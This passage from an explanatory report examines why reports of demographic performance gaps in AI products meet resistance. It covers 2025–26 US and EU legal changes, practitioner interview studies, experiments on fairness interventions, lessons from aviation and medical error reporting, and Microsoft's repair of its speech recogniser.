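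The EU's new product liability rules, which cover few performance gaps, also weaken the case for secrecy. If someone makes a plausible claim for an injury, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

### US changes in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact cases while some states have moved the other way.

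| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority |
| September 2025 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moves to close complaints that rest only on disparate impact |
| October 2025 | California's rules on automated decisions in employment take effect |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department repeals its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds |
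| January 2026 | An Illinois law bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| January 2026 | A Texas law bans AI developed or used with intent to discriminate, and provides that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent |

The federal changes make agencies less likely to use a company's own figures against it. That lowers the risk of recording a gap, but it also removes a reason to look for one. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The plaintiffs argue that its screening tools disadvantage older people.

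California's rules give employers the clearest reason to test. In a discrimination case, the court can consider an employer's bias testing or lack of it, including how good and recent the tests were, what they showed and how the employer responded. An employer that found and fixed a gap would have useful evidence, but ignoring a known gap might leave it worse off than if it had never tested. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years.

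Texas's AI law comes closer to the protection that Reuel and colleagues suggest, because it gives a company a defence if the company discovers a violation through its own testing. But the law requires intent, so an accidental gap like group C's would rarely violate it.

State AI rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to produce false results. A company that sells across the country therefore can't base its record-keeping on one state's rules or one administration's priorities, especially since a lawsuit may come years after the test.

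## Why reports meet resistance, and what helps

Legal risk is one reason companies keep gaps quiet, but most reports meet resistance long before a lawyer reads them. Suppose the head of speech recognition at the voice-command company brings the report on group C to a launch meeting. Fixing the gap will cost unbudgeted money and delay a release that has already met its criterion. Presenting the report also means telling colleagues that the product they built fails one command in five for some customers.

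### Deadlines, budgets and missing requirements

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. Six treated fairness as negotiable, and four put it first.

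One researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A data science manager said it would lose out unless someone "explicitly framed" it as a product requirement. A developer said, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off." Much of the resistance comes from this lack of a requirement. Without one, a team that ships a product with a gap doesn't feel it has decided anything, and whoever reports the gap seems to be inventing extra work.

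Deadlines add to the resistance. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a South American software company. Several said pressure for quick results had kept them from looking into bias properly. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, with little help from the company's professional testers, so the people under pressure to finish a model were often the ones checking it.

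For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the largest of these studies and one of the oldest, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said it gave fairness none. Most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness.

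Of the survey respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had already found a possible fairness problem, and most of the others suspected that their product had problems they hadn't detected, so disbelief doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. But of the roughly 70 people asked about measurement, only 23% said their team clearly had fairness metrics, and 20% said it ran automated fairness tests.

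Teams' existing metrics can discourage managers from choosing projects that help a small group. If the voice-command company bases bonuses on the overall failure rate, a manager who chooses group C's project over group A's gives up more than half of the improvement that counts towards the bonus.

Some reluctance is reasonable, because repairs can go wrong. A developer told Holstein and colleagues that improving the fairness metrics had also changed the product in ways some users disliked. Teams often couldn't predict how much extra data a repair would need, and one had to wait two weeks to find out whether it had collected enough. Several teams preferred small patches, such as blocking particular outputs, but these sometimes harmed other groups. A report will meet less resistance if it includes an estimate of what the repair will require and a plan to check for side effects.

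### The cost to the person who reports

Reporting a gap can also be unpaid work. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, about their work on responsible AI. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their jobs, and 14 did it alone. When one interviewee raised unfairness at work, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?"

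Volunteers struggled to explain the work in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers to do it. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated a model that was about to ship. Whether people were heard often depended on their seniority. One data scientist had seen ethical problems but couldn't get managers to engage with them, and said, "People weren't open for scrutinization."

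*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study, describes the same problem among people hired to work on AI ethics. They had little formal authority and had to rely on personal influence, which exposed them to considerable personal risk. The risk seemed greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, who may also be the first to notice that a product fails for people like them.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey of 217 software practitioners, complicates this. It found that women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to act on them. This and the earlier finding can both be true, since someone may feel able to speak up and still suffer for it later. The effects of race, sex and region are also hard to separate in this survey, because its two largest groups, white men from the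 Global North and Black women from the Global South, made up 57% of the sample.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues studied what happened after software engineers developed ethical concerns of any kind. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. The participants had been coding for 17 years on average, yet many lacked the power to get their concerns resolved. Worries about money or immigration status made it harder for some to press their concerns, as did workplace culture and incentives.

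Most of these researchers recruited people with an interest in the subject or asked participants to suggest colleagues. The studies therefore show how resistance works, but not what share of reports meet it. Performance gaps probably get less attention than the studies suggest in teams where nobody cares enough to volunteer for an interview.

### When a finding sounds like an accusation

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic error, such as a scale always reading two kilos too high, but most other people use it to mean prejudice. An engineer who hears that "the recogniser is biased against group C" may reasonably take this as a comment on the people who built the recogniser, and defend their intentions instead of examining the failure rate.

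Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at their organisations. Fear of publicity contributes to this. Many people declined interviews with Holstein and colleagues, often because they feared their company's name would reach the press.

People who report gaps sometimes use that fear. Some of Rakova's interviewees asked in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. Asking this can help secure a budget, but it presents the finding as a threat, which gives colleagues a reason not to put the next finding in writing.

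Showing more examples is a safer way to persuade people. A product manager working on translation told Holstein and colleagues that it would be much easier to get coworkers to accept a problem if a tool could find a hundred other instances of it. People can dismiss a single bad output as an anecdote or take it as an attack. The report on group C is harder to dispute because it shows 140 failures in 700 commands.

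### The dispute over "woke AI"

National politics has made it riskier to use the language of fairness in the United States. In January 2025, President Trump ended diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government and ordered federal contractors to certify that they run no illegal ones. That March, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked large technology companies for records of their contacts with the Biden administration about harmful or biased AI output.

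In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The order's supporters can point to a real failure. In 2024 Google's Gemini, apparently tuned to show a range of people, depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour, and Google suspended its generation of images of people. An answer is defective if the user asks for a historical scene and gets a false one. People were also uneasy about such tuning before the political fight began. A web search team told Holstein and colleagues that it had tried to vary the pictures returned for "CEO", which were mostly of white men, and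 that many users thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" results.

The order concerns the text that language models generate, so it is not an argument against a speech recogniser that makes fewer mistakes. Correctly transcribing "turn off the kitchen lights" in another dialect doesn't involve taking a position on anything. But the order lists "unconscious bias" and "intersectionality" as objectionable concepts. A vendor that sells to federal agencies might therefore prefer a report headed "failure rate for women over 65" to one headed "intersectional bias", even if the numbers are identical.

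Nobody has measured how much this climate has reduced testing or reporting inside companies. Most of the interviews and surveys described here took place before 2025, and none covered it. Ellis Monk, whose skin tone scale Google adopted, told the Associated Press in April 2025 that a change in the political mood could reduce funding for such projects. Some employees probably now keep quiet about gaps they would once have reported, but the evidence so far is mostly people's expectations.

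### An experiment on data, reminders and advice

Interviews can show what people believe would help, but to find out whether a practice works, researchers have to give it to some people and not others. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 400 programmers. Around 80% were taking a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

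Every programmer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the sort of information in a job application. They then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers checked the resulting 8.2 million predictions against people's real scores, which came from an international survey of adult skills. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

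The researchers assigned the programmers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative | A plain reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

Unrepresentative data are a common problem in hiring. An employer knows how well people performed only if it hired them, so its records contain little information about the kinds of people it used to reject.

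Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from programmers with good data working longer hours. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accurate predictions within each group, and programmers with good data responded more strongly to these rewards. An extra hour of work achieves more with good data, so people are more willing to put it in.

The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by making them less scattered. The average squared error of a set of predictions is the square of their bias plus their variance. Suppose programs underrate women by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes programmers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the average squared error falls to 325, but the programs still underrate women by 10 points on average.

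Programmers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of programmers who had received only the reminder. A company that sends engineers a guide to fairness methods should therefore check whether they can use it.

Cowgill and colleagues also tested the idea that biased programmers write biased programs. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But two men's errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, which makes it useful to combine men's and women's work. If two programs' errors have the same variance v and a correlation of r, averaging their predictions gives an error variance of v(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore removes 20% of the variance when the correlation is 0.6 and half when it is zero.

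This is the best available evidence on what helps, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random and checked the results against real test scores. But the four-page summary omits the effect sizes, so a company can't use it to compare what data and reminders achieve for the same money. The programmers also worked alone on a short assignment, most of them for a grade, and nobody could overrule them to meet a launch date. The experiment therefore shows what helps people build a fairer model, but not what gets a company to ship one.

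### An experiment on who sets the requirements

Magalhães and colleagues studied an earlier stage of development. They had pairs of students rate 24 features for an imaginary bank's loan system from 1 ("do not implement") to 4 (high priority). The researchers had classified eight of the features as fair, eight as unfair and eight as neutral. One unfair feature would flag applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

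| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQIA+ member | None |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair features rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both combined (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The paper's title says that team diversity "promotes software fairness", but the combined scores differ by less than half a feature out of 16. The pairs without an LGBTQIA+ member gave top priority to more of the fair features, though they wrote more about profit and the project's goals. The pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member mentioned inclusion more often in their written comments.

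The researchers ran no significance tests, and they couldn't randomly assign sexual orientation, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is a reason to run a larger study with professionals. It doesn't contradict Cowgill's finding about individual programmers, since noticing a harmful requirement and writing an unbiased program are different skills.

Neither experiment supports relying on colleagues from the affected group to deal with gaps. A company has other good reasons to hire diverse teams, but it will still need data from group C and a requirement that covers the group.

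### What medicine and aviation learned about reporting errors

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample of Medicare cases. In about six in ten cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report, so fear was not the only problem, and a list of reportable events might have helped. Similarly, a speech team that doesn't know a dialect gap counts as a defect will leave it out of the bug queue.

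Fear also discourages reporting. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, published research on eight hospital nursing units. She had expected well-led teams to have fewer medication errors on record, but they had more, most likely because nurses with supportive managers were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. If so, a rise in reported gaps after a company encourages reporting may be a good sign, and a manager who promises to halve the number of open fairness defects may only discourage people from filing them.

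Aviation protects people who report safety problems as well as encouraging them. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The system has collected many warnings, but because reporting is voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

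Software companies have borrowed the idea for blameless reviews, in which a team asks how its process allowed a failure instead of who caused it. For group C, the team would ask why the test set contained so few of the group's speakers and why the release criterion covered only the average. This approach suits demographic gaps because they rarely come from one person's mistake.

The comparison with pilots' safety reports has limits. Pilots have a strong interest in safety because they are on the plane, whereas an engineer in group A loses nothing if the product keeps failing group C. A pilot's report also usually describes a past event, while a gap continues to harm people until someone pays to fix it. And a blameless review suits mistakes better than deliberate decisions, such as when British police chiefs withdrew a fix that had reduced the bias in their face search.

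Edmondson's study and the NASA system make it plausible that people report more when reporting is safe and they know what to report. But the study shows a correlation in eight units, and neither source shows that blameless reviews reduce performance gaps.

### Moral arguments and business arguments

Organisational researchers call the effort to win managers' attention for a problem "issue selling". The usual advice has been to make a business case. Scott Sonenshein found in 2006 that employees who raised social issues at work tended to use more economic and less moral language in public than when they explained the same issues privately.

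Employees who report a performance gap may not need to make a purely economic case for fixing it. In *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), David Mayer and colleagues found that moral language was effective when employees also tied the issue to their organisation's own values or mission. Managers then expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Purely economic arguments didn't have the advantage people had assumed.

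The finding probably carries over to companies that already promise a product for everyone. Telling managers "We said this works for every English speaker, and for group C it doesn't" makes a moral argument based on the company's own advertising. This approach is less likely to work where the company doesn't act on its stated values, or where managers hear any moral claim as part of the dispute over DEI. The research was also about social issues in general, not error rates.

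A business case can fail to justify a repair. Suppose each user brings the voice-command company $15 a year and the repair for group C costs $500,000. The group's 20,000 users bring in $300,000, so even if all of them were about to leave, the repair wouldn't pay for itself within a year. If the product could attract speakers of the dialect in proportion to their share of the population, it would have 100,000 of them, and the same calculation would give $1.5 million. Someone who argues only from revenue has to accept that a repair may not be worth making when the group is small or poor.

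Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed used a narrower economic argument, that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. This argument helps because it treats the repair as necessary and leaves only the timing open. But it depends on finding the gap early, and about half of the practitioners in Holstein's survey said it was very accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment.

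### What practitioners recommend

Most other advice comes from people describing what they wish they had, such as a company-wide list of groups to test. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 62% of those asked said that help identifying relevant groups would be at least very useful. With such a list, employees also don't have to argue that a group deserves to be tested. But a general list can miss what matters for a particular product. A director working on machine-learning tools pointed out that for software that grades essays, the important division may be between native and non-native speakers. A company could require a short common list and have each team add to it.

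Shared test data would save teams from starting from scratch. One developer credited a carefully built test set with revealing that an image captioner often labelled women doctors as nurses. Teams also need to share knowledge. Customers had complained that image captioning software failed to recognise celebrities from some countries, and the developer couldn't choose new photos of Taiwanese stars without knowing what they looked like. Cowgill's experiment shows the value of good training data, so it is reasonable to expect good test data to help too, but nobody has compared companies that share test sets with companies that don't.

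Setting release criteria before anyone sees the results has better support, though the evidence comes from psychology. In experiments by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), people choosing between a man and a woman for police chief tended to decide that whichever qualifications the man had were the important ones. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning about the candidates, the preference for the man disappeared. A product team that sets a limit after learning that group C's failure rate is 20% faces a similar temptation to decide that 20% is acceptable.

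The practitioner interviews are consistent with this, since several of the people Boufaied and colleagues spoke to ignored fairness because no one had made it a requirement. Criteria agreed in advance can still be too lenient, and managers can still waive them. But with criteria in place, someone who reports a gap late is asking the team to meet a standard it has already accepted rather than to do a favour.

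Naming an owner for each gap would make clear who is responsible for it. The closest measurement of whether this helps comes from research on hiring and promotion. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared the diversity policies of 708 US workplaces over three decades. Making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity was followed by the broadest increases in women and Black people in management, while training meant to reduce managers' bias did the least. Workplaces that appoint someone may also be more committed in other ways, and findings about promotion may not apply to word error rates. Even so, the result suggests, as Cowgill's does, that reminding people to be fair achieves less than changing the conditions in which they work.

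Many people recommend executive sponsorship, but almost no one has measured its effect. Rakova and colleagues report that champions in a few organisations persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get resources. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* attributes much of the trouble that ethics workers face to a lack of support from leaders. Sponsorship plausibly helps when a team needs a launch date moved and the sponsor has the authority to move it. But the work may stop when the sponsor leaves, unless its budget and release criteria have become part of the company's routine.

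Practitioners also want their employers to reward the work. In Cowgill's experiment, rewards for accuracy had more effect on programmers with good data. This suggests that the voice-command company should collect recordings from group C before it ties anyone's bonus to the group's failure rate. Without those recordings, the bonus would mostly encourage people to dispute the measurement.

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups recommended giving people at many levels the power to veto an AI system, with protection for whistleblowers. Most companies are unlikely to accept this, and no one has tested it. The participants also said that such measures depend on each other, since an open staff meeting achieves little if people are afraid to speak.

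### How Microsoft repaired its speech recogniser

Microsoft's response to the 2020 study of speech recognisers shows how a company can treat a performance gap as engineering work. Koenecke and colleagues found that Microsoft's system got 27% of words wrong for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Those were the lowest error rates of the five companies tested, so Microsoft could have answered that its competitors were worse.

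According to its 2022 post introducing the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft looked for the fault in its own process. It concluded that its pre-release tests had not accounted well enough for the ways people from different backgrounds and regions speak. It then hired a sociolinguist, a specialist in how speech varies between social groups, and set out to collect more varied recordings.

Collecting voice recordings raised questions that a crash report would not, such as how to approach communities respectfully. Microsoft also concluded that it should have brought in experts earlier. It wrote the process it had followed into the Standard's fairness goals so that other teams would look for demographic performance gaps before release.

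But the post gives no error rates from before or after the work, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft's repair succeeded. By contrast, outsiders retested the gender classifiers from *Gender Shades* and measured the improvement. The post is also the company's own account, written to introduce a policy, and it mentions no disagreement about cost or delay. Microsoft started the work only in response to a study published by outsiders, which fits the reactive pattern that practitioners describe.

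### Whether neutral language lowers conflict or postpones it

A team can report that "the recogniser discriminates against group C" or that "20% of group C's commands fail, and the limit is 10%". People who favour the second wording argue that it gets the problem fixed sooner, because colleagues can check the claim and already know how to do the work it calls for.

Widder and colleagues offer some support for this. They sorted engineers' concerns by how much of the organisation's purpose each called into question, from bugs through features and whole products to the company's reason for existing. Bugs were often the easiest to raise. One engineer who noticed a fault in a simulation of construction cranes found colleagues eager to investigate, and they traced it to a data entry error. At the other end, an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern, because resolving it would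 have meant closing the business.

Critics reply that neutral wording works only until fixing the problem means giving something up. The crane fault was easy to raise because nobody wanted cranes to fall and several accidents had already made people nervous. Another of Widder's interviewees suggested that a virtual reality product should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand, as a rival's did. The suggestion was equally practical, but the answer was "well, nobody asked for it". In the British police case, a laboratory described the bias in careful technical terms, but there was still conflict once the fix reduced the number of leads.

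Fixing a bug can also delay asking whether the product should exist. Four years after nearly closing the gap in its gender classifier, Microsoft announced in its post on the Standard that it would retire the feature, along with others that guess people's age or emotional state from their faces. A defender of neutral language could answer that users had a better product in the meantime, and that the fix didn't stop Microsoft from retiring the feature later.

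Both sides are probably right about different stages. Neutral language reduces arguments about whether a problem exists and whether anyone is to blame, but it can't settle who gives up money, time or leads to fix it. A company that agrees on limits for every group before testing can argue about that early, when nobody knows which team will have to give something up. A company that sets limits only after finding a gap has the argument at the launch meeting, where the person reporting the gap is in the weakest position.

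No published experiment has compared describing the same performance gap as a defect with describing it as discrimination. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing managers identical figures for group C, using one wording for half of them and the other wording for the rest, and asking each to commit to a repair date. If 60% agreed under one wording and 40% under the other, about 97 managers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Learning which wording led to more finished repairs would take longer, because the researchers would have to measure group C's failure rate again after the deadline.
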